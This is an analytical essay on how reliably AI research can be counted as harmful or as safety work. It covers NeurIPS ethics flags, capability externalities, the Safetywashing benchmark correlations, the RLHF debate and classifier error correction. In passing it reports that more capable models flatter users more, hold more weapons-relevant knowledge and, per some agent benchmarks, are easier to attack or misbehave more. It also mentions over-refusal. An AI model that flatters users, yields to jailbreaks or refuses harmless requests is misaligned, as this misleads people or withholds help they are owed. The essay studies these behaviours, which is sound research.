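The rate of flagged papers probably depends heavily on the review procedure. In 2023, for instance, reviewers of ordinary papers had to name at least one specific concern when they flagged a paper, which they had not had to do in 2022. The organisers welcomed the fall in 2023 as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but the rate rose sharply in 2024, which makes that explanation less likely. The count for 2022 is also uncertain, because *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) gives figures that add up to 500 flagged papers, not 474.

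Most flags have little to do with dangerous technology. The form also covers copyright, consent, plagiarism, bias and privacy. In 2023, reviewers flagged 76 of the 12,345 main-track papers (0.6%) for "inappropriate potential applications and impact", the concern closest to what people mean by harmful research. In 2021 they flagged 52 for this concern, also 0.6% of submissions. Reviewers in 2023 flagged 11% of papers that present new datasets, against 3.2% of other papers. They might well flag a dataset of medical scans because the patients never gave consent, even though its only likely use is to detect tumours.

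Reviewers also disagree about which papers to flag. In 2021, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees as an experiment. Bengio and colleagues report that one committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

Ecologists use a similar overlap to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. Applied to the two committees, the calculation is:

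23 × 22 / 3 ≈ 169 papers

This would be 19% of the 882 papers, more than six times the official rate. The estimate is very rough because it rests on just three papers that both committees flagged. It also assumes that every flag was correct, and many weren't. In about 35% of flagged papers with two ethics reviews, neither reviewer saw an ethical issue. If a third of each committee's flags were mistaken but the three shared flags were correct, the estimate drops to about 75 papers, or 8.5%. Some problems are easier to spot than others, which would push the true figure back up. On either estimate, each committee missed most of the papers that deserved a flag.

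Later reviews had similar trouble. In 2022, Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 main-track papers that reviewers had flagged, and in 50 of the 81 flagged dataset papers. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, written for reviewers of language research, say that many papers are flagged merely because they lack an ethics section.

The organisers found some of the missed papers by searching for keywords. In 2021 these included papers on surveillance and on generating artificial faces or voices, and the 2022 search used terms such as "facial recognition". Kalluri's team would have put much of this work in its 90%, so one count can include the kind of paper that the other leaves out.

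### Comparing the counts

| Count | Items | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalluri and colleagues, by hand | 100 patent-cited papers | Does the paper deal with data about people? | 90% |
| Kalluri and colleagues, by keyword | Patent-cited papers from the 2010s | Does any citing patent contain a surveillance word? | 79% |
| Global Risk Index | 57 leading biological tools | Are the tool's capabilities and availability a high concern? | 23% |
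| NeurIPS, 2024 | 17,491 submissions | Did a reviewer raise any ethical concern? | 5.5% |
| NeurIPS, 2023 | 12,345 main-track submissions | Did a reviewer object to possible uses or impact? | 0.6% |

The counts in the table use very different thresholds, so they don't show that computer vision is 150 times as harmful as machine learning in general. A paper enters the first row if its method works on pictures of people, which takes no judgement about harm. It enters the last row only if a reviewer, who is mainly there to check the mathematics, thinks its likely uses are bad enough to call in a specialist. Applying the NeurIPS question to the papers in Kalluri's study would probably give a small share, and applying Kalluri's question to NeurIPS papers would give a share much larger than 0.6%.

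Averaging the figures wouldn't help either, because all of them can miss the same paper. For example, people who worry about superintelligence would consider a paper showing how to halve the computing power needed to train a large language model among the riskiest of the year. But that paper would use no images of people and describe no biological tool, and a NeurIPS reviewer would have little reason to flag it.

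For the same reason, one can't subtract any of these shares from 100% and call the remainder benign. For NeurIPS in 2024, the remainder is 94.5% of submissions, but reviewers only left a box unticked for those papers and never declared them harmless. In the computer-vision sample, the remainder is 10%, made up of 9% that did not specify what their "objects" were and 1% that dealt only with non-human data. Even that 1% need not be harmless, since a program for picking out tanks in aerial photographs could fall in that class.

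The 29 biological tools outside the Red and Amber groups come closest to a benign class, because specialists examined them. But the specialists concluded only that nobody needed to act immediately. Zakaria warns that the risk from a biological tool changes fundamentally when someone connects it to a general-purpose AI system that can plan and carry out a series of steps. A tool in the lowest group could therefore become a concern even if the tool itself doesn't change.

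To estimate a benign share, someone would have to look for evidence that papers are harmless and count separately those for which the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose reviewers correctly flag 40 of 1,000 papers as worrying, and specialists then study a random 100 of the other 960. They judge 70 harmless and ten worrying, and cannot decide about 20. The best estimate is that 67% of all the papers are benign, 14% are worrying and 19% are undecided, whereas counting every unflagged paper as benign would give a benign share of 96%. The keyword searches at NeurIPS could not produce such an estimate, because they covered only the kinds of problem that the organisers already knew to look for.

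## Can one tell whether a safety paper also makes AI more capable?

One can only partly tell whether a safety paper also makes AI more capable. A researcher can test how a new safety method changes a model's scores before publishing it, but nobody can test what other people will later build with it. So safety papers can't simply be counted in the benign share, because an unknown number of them have also made AI systems more powerful.

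### Capability externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, explain how to check whether safety work also makes AI more capable, a side effect called a capability externality. They count reasoning, decision-making and accuracy on typical tasks among general capabilities.

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the idea using a graph of three models, with a safety metric on one axis and general capability on the other. Model A is the starting point. Model B scores higher than A on the safety metric and no higher on capability. Model C scores higher on both. Hendrycks and Mazeika think only B is clearly safer, even though B and C do equally well on the safety metric. The overall effect of C is uncertain because a more intelligent model can avoid more accidents, but a malicious person can also do more harm with it.

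They therefore advise safety researchers to report both the change in the safety metric and the change in some measure of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. More cautious researchers can also show that their method leaves capability roughly unchanged.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use truthfulness as an example of a safety goal that needs splitting up. A model can become more truthful by becoming more accurate, better calibrated or more honest. Asked for the capital of Australia, an accurate model answers "Canberra". A well-calibrated model that is right about such questions 60% of the time gives 60% as its confidence. An honest model reports whatever it internally represents as true, even if that is "Sydney". Raising accuracy advances general capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety researchers work on calibration and honesty.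 If a paper reports only a higher "truthfulness" score, the improvement could have come from any of the three.

Their other worked example is anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. They plotted various image models' anomaly detection scores against their ImageNet accuracy and found that more accurate ordinary models also tend to detect anomalies better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models with 70% accuracy typically score 75 on anomaly detection and models with 80% accuracy typically score 80. A researcher who raises accuracy from 70% to 80% can report a five-point gain in safety, but any team that built a more accurate model would have got the same five points. A researcher who reaches 80 on anomaly detection while accuracy stays at 70% has made a safety gain that greater capability doesn't explain. The plot shows that such gains are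 possible.

### X-Risk Sheets

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own papers. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's potential. Eight of the 15 questions are about how the work might reduce that risk, six are about the balance between safety and capability, and the last is for other comments. In one of the six, researchers name a way the work could hasten general capabilities. They also tick a box if the work helps with any of a long list of general goals, including efficiency, planning, reasoning and helpfulness. Hendrycks and Mazeika caution that no single answer is decisive.

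They filled in sheets for five papers, and two of these show why the boxes are hard to use. One paper introduced a form of adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs designed to fool it. The method lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training more expensive, so the paper seems to have no capability externalities. But other researchers later found versions that improved the overall performance of language models. The sheet mentions this but leaves the boxes blank because the later finding was not part of the original work.

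The other paper, on the Jiminy Cricket games, tests whether AI agents behave morally in text adventures. The researchers modified a widely used software library so that it generated text more efficiently and their experiments could finish in a reasonable time. The sheet lists this as a contribution to capabilities research, but the box is again blank because other tools already gave similar speedups.

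Both decisions are defensible. Still, Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote the Jiminy Cricket paper, and people who grade their own work have a reason to leave boxes blank. The sheets' written answers are more useful than the ticks. If someone counted the ticks to estimate what share of safety research has no capability externality, the result would depend mostly on how strictly researchers read the questions.

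### Measuring the overlap across many models

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), including Hendrycks and Mazeika, tried to replace such judgements with measurement. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. They wanted to know which safety benchmarks, the standard tests that safety papers try to raise scores on, mostly measure general capability.

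Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on a set of capability tests. For the main results they used 26 chat models and 12 tests, which cover subjects such as school mathematics, common sense and medicine. The scores form a table B, with one row for each model and one column for each test.
2. Rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counts for more just because its scores are more spread out.
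3. Use principal component analysis to find the weighting of the tests that separates the models most. If the vector PC₁ holds these weights, the capability score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ, a weighted sum of its rescaled scores.
4. Rank the models by capability score, rank them again by their scores on a safety benchmark, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

The Spearman correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. When there are no ties among n models, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is:

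1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

For example, suppose five models rank the same on safety as on capability, except that the top two are swapped, as are the bottom two. Four models are then off by one rank, so the sum of d² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

A single number summarized capability fairly well, capturing about 71% of the variation among the chat models. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark whose correlation with capability is about that high behaves much like another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

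| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Following human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Ethics | ETHICS (recognising moral norms) | 82.2% |
| | MACHIAVELLI (behaviour in story games) | −49.9% |
| | Sycophancy (repeating the user's opinion) | −66.8% |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
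| Overseeing stronger AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% |
| | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resisting attacks | ANLI (misleading text) | 81.5% |
| | Human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP, biology | −87.5% |

A higher score means a safer model in every row, so a negative figure means that more capable models did worse in that area. For example, more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and they knew more that could help someone make a biological weapon. Overall, around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability.

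The two calibration rows are the most instructive, because they are two ways of measuring the same property. The Brier score adds up two quantities:

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

This formula applies to a model that states the same confidence every time, and a lower score is better. The first term is the calibration error. The second shrinks as a model's accuracy rises above 50%, whatever confidence it states. A weak model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A stronger model that is right 95% of the time and always states 85% confidence is less well calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575, about a quarter of the weak model's. RMS calibration error uses only the first term, so it ranks the weak model higher. A paper that reported the Brier scores could therefore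 present a stronger model as a better calibrated one even though all its numbers were correct.

Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and others have cited scores from one part of the BBQ bias test as evidence of safety, although those scores correlate with capability at 76.8%. That part asks questions whose answers are stated in the text, as a control for the ambiguous part. The team also suspects that people often call a paper safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it. If so, the counts of safety papers contain some that were included because of who wrote them.

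### How much a correlation proves

A high correlation shows that capable models tend to score well on a benchmark, but not that a particular paper made anything more capable. A researcher might teach a model to reject common misconceptions, which would raise its TruthfulQA score while its mathematics and general knowledge stayed the same. TruthfulQA's correlation would still be 81.2%, but the paper would have no measurable capability externality. Ren and colleagues accept this for the Brier score, which they say can isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. They object that researchers rarely keep to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, because building a stronger model is an easy way to get the top score.

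A low correlation with capability proves even less. A benchmark that gave each model a random score would measure nothing, but its correlation would be near zero. A method that raises a weakly correlated safety score could also raise capability, because the correlation comes from comparing existing models, not from testing the new method.

Some of the low figures are also imprecise. CrowS-Pairs, for example, has a measured correlation of 28.5%. If the calculation used all 26 chat models and they are treated as independent, that figure is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −10% to 60%, so the true correlation could be low or nearly as high as those for the capability tests. The high figures are more precise. For TruthfulQA, the same calculation gives a range of roughly 60% to 90%.

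Ren and colleagues' data do not justify their dismissal of scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They show that GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, measures capability when models answer the questions on their own. But oversight researchers can also use GPQA to test whether a weaker judge reaches the right answer with a stronger model's help. The stronger model's accuracy on its own does not determine how well the judge will do.

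### What later studies found

The main finding has held up in a larger study. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks with technical problems. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strong but negative. The general pattern was similar for models from before and after October 2024.

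Tests of refusal (whether a model turns down harmful requests) and over-refusal (whether it also turns down harmless ones) were a clear exception. They appeared to measure distinct properties, and models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

Desai and colleagues also found that two benchmarks tended to rank models similarly if they were scored in the same way, for instance by having another language model grade the answers. The scoring method mattered more than whether the benchmarks were meant to measure the same thing. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use correlations as labels, because part of the correlation between a safety test and a capability test may come from both being multiple-choice.

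The correlation can also depend on which statistic one takes from a single test. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and picks out the unsafe ones. The official R-Judge score correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model correctly judged harmless correlated at only 0.16 with MMLU scores. Both figures come from the same answers by the same 20 models.

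The second figure had been 0.85 when the team had tested only nine models. Another early result, an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, had a correlation of −0.64 among seven models and 0.02 among 18. When the team drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so claims about safety and capability that rest on a handful of models deserve little trust.

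Other recent benchmarks disagree about the direction of the relation:

- *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests how safely agents plan long tasks on a computer, found that models better at following instructions were generally safer.
- *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models take harmful actions, found almost no relation, with a correlation of about 0.10.
- *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark based on human rights, found that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 added 0.71 to the capability score and took 0.09 off the average score for avoiding harm.
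- *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, notes preliminary evidence from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more.

These results are compatible because they concern different behaviour, but they make it unlikely that anyone will find a single figure for how much "safety" overlaps with "capability". Researchers have not even settled which tests measure which. *PropensityBench* measures capability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, while *Safetywashing* includes the same ratings as a measure of alignment.

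### Effects on scores and effects on the field

A capability label can refer to either of two effects. The first is the method's immediate effect on a model. Researchers measure this by training or adjusting the same model with and without the method, then comparing both versions on safety and capability tests. These experiments have the usual problems of noise and choice of tests, but they can give an answer by the time the paper is published.

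The second effect is on the field. Other researchers may reuse the method for something else, as they did with adversarial training. It may attract investors, or make a product reliable enough for a company to release. These effects take years and depend on decisions others have yet to make. They can be large even when the first effect is zero. A method that stopped a chatbot from insulting customers might leave its test scores unchanged and still persuade a bank to buy it, and the bank's money could help pay for a more powerful model.

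Some people would not call that a capability externality, since the method made the model more useful but not more intelligent. This narrower definition has the advantage of being measurable. But people who worry that dangerous AI will arrive too soon care about anything that speeds its arrival, including revenue from more useful models.

### Human feedback

The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is almost entirely about the second effect. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He wanted a basic way to get AI to do what people want, so that researchers could find its faults and move on to harder problems. In mid-2017 he and a colleague tried it on a language model, but the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Five years later, OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT.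 One of the method's main developers could not foresee this from an early test, so an outsider labelling his first paper had little chance of foreseeing it.

The case against RLHF is that it made ChatGPT good enough to sell, and ChatGPT then set off a race. A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

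Christiano replied that ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations. In his view, it caused a sensation because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how far language models had come. He pointed to two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which the company trained to imitate answers that human raters had liked, and text-davinci-003, which it trained with reinforcement learning. He thought the difference between them was modest.

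This is the closest thing to an experiment in the dispute, but it is a poor one because, as other commenters noted, OpenAI may also have changed the training data or the underlying model. The critic also cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, on the theory that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and that its wild behaviour made it unsellable. But that behaviour may show only that Microsoft trained it badly.

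The two narrowed their disagreement by putting numbers on it. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be 2–5%, which Christiano could accept. Christiano guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic guessed eight to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the extra money would go to the companies most intent on building it. Christiano guessed that his own part in RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

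These are all guesses, as both men said. They are still more informative than a label, because readers can compare the value of the research with the value of a delay of four or 16 weeks.

Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that Christiano's work made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by speeding up capabilities if they would not have. Christiano rejected both claims. He replied that doing something earlier matters even if someone else would have done it later, and that this applies to the benefits as well as the harms. If the work did speed up capabilities, he said, one has to weigh that harm against the good it did. I find his logic convincing, but it doesn't settle how to label the work, because that depends on how large the benefits and harms were.

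Christiano does not think that all work on RLHF counts as alignment research either. He wants researchers to show that each project addresses an important failure, and rejects the vague assumption that progress on RLHF is progress on alignment. The *Safetywashing* results support him, since scores on both tests of how well models satisfy human preferences rose with capability.

### Interpretability

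Interpretability may speed up capabilities because an engineer who understands how a model produces its answers is better placed to build an improved one. There is at least one example. Interpretability researchers had described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. In 2022, the designers of H3, a proposed alternative to the standard design for language models, used a task based on induction heads to find out what rival designs lacked, then built H3 to supply it.

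However, it is hard to name a leading model whose accuracy comes from interpretability research. H3 was a research project and did not replace the standard design. Judging by this record, interpretability has improved capabilities much less than RLHF has, and perhaps hardly at all.

The record is incomplete, though, because leading companies keep the details of their best models secret. An engineer who used an interpretability tool to find a flaw in the training data might never publish the fact. The field is also changing. A technique that explains a small part of a small model has little commercial use, but one that reliably explained why a large model makes mistakes would be very valuable commercially. Good interpretability research may therefore increase capabilities more, as a side effect, than mediocre research does. Even if past work had not made AI more capable, that would be weak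 evidence that the next success won't.

The correlation method cannot help with interpretability either. Ren and colleagues left it out because it has no well-established benchmarks, so they had no safety score to compare with capability. Interpretability is one of the four areas that make up most of the safety papers in the conference counts.

### Should safety researchers avoid every externality?

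Hendrycks and Mazeika think that cautious researchers should try to. They argue that plenty of important safety problems need no advance in capability, that thousands of other people are already working on capabilities, and that safety researchers can use whatever those people produce. (How far safety research depends on having stronger models is itself in dispute.)

Christiano objects that the rule would exclude too much. Making AI do what people want also makes it more useful, so safety researchers who avoided every useful result would have to avoid much of their own subject and would lose the practical experience of making their ideas work. He compares the rule to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn the public against new ones. He adds that safety researchers are a small part of the AI field and are not trying to accelerate it, so their accidental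 contribution is probably a small part of total progress.

A common reply to this worry is that someone else would soon make the same discovery. *Project Proposal*, an undated forum post by a safety researcher, puts the likely delay at about six months. The researcher mostly agrees with the reply, having given up several ambitious capabilities projects and then watched other people do them, but warns that researchers have an obvious motive to believe it. The researcher knew of nobody who had examined the question systematically.

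Suppose a safety method brings dangerous AI forward by one week. If an extra year of preparation would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, losing a week raises it by about 0.02 points, and the method is worth publishing if its safety benefit lowers the chance by more than that. If an extra year would lower the chance by ten points, the benefit must exceed about 0.2 points. A method with a safety benefit of 0.1 points is therefore beneficial on the first assumption and harmful on the second.

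## How far can the labels be trusted?

The labels are good enough to show large trends, such as the growth of safety research at the big conferences, but not to measure a rare class to within a percentage point. A classifier that labels 95% of papers correctly can still put a rare class's share at three times its true value.

### Small errors and rare classes

Sensitivity is the share of papers in a class that a classifier catches. Specificity is the share of papers outside the class that it correctly leaves out. If 2% of 10,000 papers are about safety, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity catches 180 of the 200 safety papers, but it also wrongly accepts 5% of the other 9,800, or 490 papers. It therefore labels 670 papers, or 6.7% of the total, as safety papers, and only 27% of those are about safety.

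The two kinds of error don't cancel out, because papers outside the class outnumber those in it 49 to 1. This classifier would overestimate the share of any class that makes up less than a third of the papers and underestimate the share of any larger one.

Anyone who knows both rates can undo the error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. They apply it to language models that grade answers, but it works equally well for models that sort papers. It starts from the share that an imperfect classifier will report on average:

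reported share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, that is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.017 / 0.85, which is 2%.

Specificity is hard to measure precisely enough. A reported share of 6.7% implies a true share of 2% if specificity is 95%, but the true share would be 0.8% if specificity were 94% and 3.1% if it were 96%. Measuring specificity to within one point either way takes roughly 1,800 hand-labelled papers from outside the class. Sensitivity matters much less, since lowering it from 90% to 80% only moves the corrected share from 2% to 2.3%.

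The correction also fails for very poor classifiers. If a classifier labels papers at random, its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, and the formula divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable well before the sum falls to 1.

Finally, the error rates have to hold for the papers being counted. Rates from a convenient set of examples can be badly wrong for a whole collection, so *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing the hand-labelled sample in the same way as the data. Researchers can't always do this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, used a classifier to find similar items in different reviews. The researchers measured its sensitivity (61 of 70) and specificity (91 of 94) and applied the correction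 to 65,704 pairs. But their test set contained no pairs in which humans had written both reviews, so they had to assume that the error rates were the same for those, which they call plausible but untested.

### Agreement between labellers

Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires knowing the right answers. For AI safety, the closest thing to a right answer is a human label, and people disagree about which labels are correct.

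The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of papers to which two people give the same label, but it flatters them when the class is rare. If each of two people marks 20 of 1,000 papers as safety research, and only ten papers are on both lists, they agree on 98% of the papers. Yet half of each person's safety papers are missing from the other's list. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

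kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Two people who each picked 2% of papers at random would agree on 96.08% of papers on average. The observed agreement here is 98%, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49.

Kappa tends to be especially low for safety. In *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) sorted 144 papers from a workshop on trustworthy language technology under six labels, allowing more than one label per paper. One author and two language models each labelled every paper. Both models matched the author on more than 90% of decisions. For privacy, kappa between the author and either model was 0.88, but for "machine ethics and safety" it was only 0.53 and 0.51, the lowest of the six. They attribute this to overlapping concepts.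 For instance, a paper about attacks that weaken a chatbot's safeguards is about both safety and robustness.

### How well have the AI counts been checked?

ETO published more about its errors than most. Other researchers at its parent centre independently relabelled 256 of the articles its staff had labelled by hand, and the two sets of labels matched 75% of the time. Among the articles ETO kept for testing, the classifier found 79.8% of those that staff had marked as safety research, and 73.1% of the articles it picked had that label.

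ETO does not report specificity, but its other scores imply that it was about 87% and that about 31% of the test articles were on safety. If the 256 articles had a similar mix, chance alone would produce 57% agreement, and kappa would be only about 0.4.

These error rates can't be right for AI research as a whole. A classifier with 87% specificity would wrongly accept 13% of articles that aren't about safety, so its safety share could hardly be as low as ETO's 2% or 3%. Putting ETO's 2% into the correction gives a true share of about −16%. The rates are probably wrong for the whole field because staff labelled articles they had collected as potentially relevant to safety, which are harder to sort than a typical paper on crop yields or speech recognition.

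The real specificity must therefore be much higher, but nobody outside ETO can work out how much higher from the published figures. If sensitivity is 79.8% everywhere, a reported share of 3% would mean a true share of 3.2% with a specificity of 99.5%, 2.5% with 99%, and 1.3% with 98%. Lowering the assumed specificity by 1.5 percentage points more than halves the estimated share of safety research.

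An outsider could settle this with fairly little effort, because ETO also releases its labels as an add-on to OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. They would check one random sample of the articles marked as safety research and another of the rest. Suppose 365 of 500 marked articles turn out to be safety research, as do ten of 2,000 unmarked ones. If 3% of all articles are marked, the estimated true share would be 0.03 × 73% + 0.97 × 0.5%, or about 2.7%. This method doesn't require any assumption about how error rates carry over from one collection to another.

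The AI Safety Research Tracker comes with its code, its instructions to the model and the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so a reader can dispute any single label. But it doesn't report sensitivity or specificity, and the published reasoning can't replace them. A model can give a plausible reason for a wrong label, and reading its reasons for the papers it accepted won't reveal the safety papers it missed.

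*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which examines whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities, includes the most detailed check of a similar classifier. Silva and Oduro had one language model screen 69,290 papers from ten conferences and a related model reread the candidates. They then repeated both steps on samples with a model from a different company. The models agreed closely on which papers to keep as safety or ethics research (kappa 0.89), but agreed less on whether safety or ethics was central to a paper or a side note (kappa 0.46).

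That second decision cut safety's share of papers from 4.6% after the first screening to 3.1%, by removing papers in which safety was a side note. The low kappa may partly reflect a weak second model, since a human reviewer sided with the main model in 29 of 34 disputes over this question.

The reviewer, one of the two authors, looked only at papers on which the models disagreed, so nobody would have noticed if both models made the same mistake. Silva and Oduro rightly say that their human check does not measure accuracy across the whole collection.

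Silva and Oduro also compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who counted safety and ethics papers at many of the same conferences. Roytburg and Miller had tested their language model on 120 decisions, and it matched their two annotators on 91% and 94% of them. (They report a kappa of 0.925 between the annotators, but that is exactly 111 out of 120, the plain agreement rate.) Yet of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller's method labelled as safety research, Silva and Oduro's screening put only 27.3% in that class. It put 31.0% under reliability, 32.1% under general machine learning and 9.6% under ethics.

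Both classifiers may be working correctly. One team counted robustness and the verification of ordinary systems as safety research, while the other counted only work on highly capable AI. A classifier's labels can therefore match those of its makers more than nine times in ten, but those of another competent team only about one time in four. Better models won't close this gap, because even a perfect model would apply the definition it was given. The two teams' definitions of ethics research were closer, and they agreed on 81% of ethics papers.

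The labels are more reliable for the trend in safety research than for its share in any given year. In Silva and Oduro's data, safety research rises steeply after 2023 whether or not one includes papers that treat safety as a side note, and the Tracker has a similar rise. A roughly constant error rate can distort every year's share without creating a thirteen-fold rise.

The choice of model and instructions can also influence the result. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested this on 37 labelling tasks, mostly unrelated to AI safety, and found that the labels led to wrong scientific conclusions in 31% of cases with the best models and 50% with the smallest. High accuracy did little to prevent this, as some tasks with excellent scores still produced wrong conclusions more than half the time. The study advises researchers to fix their model and instructions in advance and to report every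 combination they try. Someone who adjusts the instructions until the safety share looks plausible may be correcting errors, but may also be fitting the result to what they already believed.

### A test on dual-use research

Labels for dangerous research are even harder to check than labels for safety research. The fullest published test is on biology. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 52,713 preprints from bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review, and used a keyword search to select 2,361 of them. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored the 1,000 most recent of these three times, from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria for dual-use concern. The team flagged a preprint if its average score across the three runs was at least 3 on any criterion.

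They flagged 232 of the 1,000 preprints, or 23.2%. This share doesn't apply to biology as a whole, because the keyword search had already removed more than 95% of the preprints. If the 1,000 are typical of the 2,361 that the search kept, about 548 would be flagged in all. That is 1.0% of the collection, provided none of the preprints without a keyword would be flagged.

That condition matters because the group without a keyword is so large. If only 1% of those preprints deserved a flag, they would add about 500 and nearly double the total. The team scored 500 of them at random as a control, and the average across all criteria was just 0.020. This is reassuring, but the average doesn't show how many preprints would be flagged. In the most extreme case, with the points concentrated on as few criteria as possible, it could be 56 of the 500.

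Flagging a paper for meeting any one criterion also makes false alarms more likely. If each of 17 criteria independently had a 1.5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless paper, together they would flag 23% of harmless papers. Real criteria overlap, so the effect is smaller in practice, but nobody can tell how much smaller without human labels for comparison.

Sharma and colleagues made an easier check, which was whether GPT-4.1 gave consistent results across three runs. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but also works for scores and for more than two sets of labels. By a common convention, an alpha of 0.80 is enough for reliable conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80 across the 17 criteria, and eight of them reached 0.67. Two of the paper's tables use different names for some of the same criteria, so it is not always clear which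 criterion a number describes.

Even a perfect alpha would show only that the model scored consistently, because it could make the same mistake all three times. Scores from different models agreed much less. On the keyword-selected preprints, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 1.162, while gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, gave 0.19, about a sixth as high. A cut-off of 3 cannot mean the same thing for both models, and the 23.2% would probably have been far lower if the team had used gpt-oss-120b.

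The team treats the scores as evidence that the method works, because irrelevant papers scored near zero and every group differed from random scoring. The near-zero scores show that the models can separate other research from biology papers with worrying keywords. Differing from random scoring is very weak evidence, since a model that gave every paper a zero would also do so.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their labels lack large-scale human validation, and they don't claim that the flagged preprints are dangerous. Their 1% is best read as the share of preprints that one model, given one set of instructions, flagged from their summaries as worth a closer look.

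### What an abstract leaves out

Nearly all of these classifiers use only titles and abstracts, but 51% of the articles in ETO's collection have no abstract. That collection covers every field of research, so the share for AI articles may be different.

An abstract describes what the authors think is new and important, which may not be what makes the work risky. In biology, as Sharma and colleagues note, the details that matter most for misuse are usually in the methods, supplements and code. In AI, a paper on testing chatbots might come with code that makes training cheaper, but its abstract might mention only the tests. Reading only the abstract can also make harmless work look worrying, if the full paper describes safeguards or shows that the method barely works.

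The usual checks can't detect errors that come from reading only the title and abstract. ETO's staff, Gupta and colleagues' annotator and Silva and Oduro's reviewer all judged papers from those parts alone, just as the models did. A human and a model that read the same 200 words can agree on a label and both be wrong because of something in the other 10,000. To measure how often this happens, experts would have to label a random sample of papers from the abstracts, label them again from the full texts and code, and count how many labels change.

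### Writing for the label

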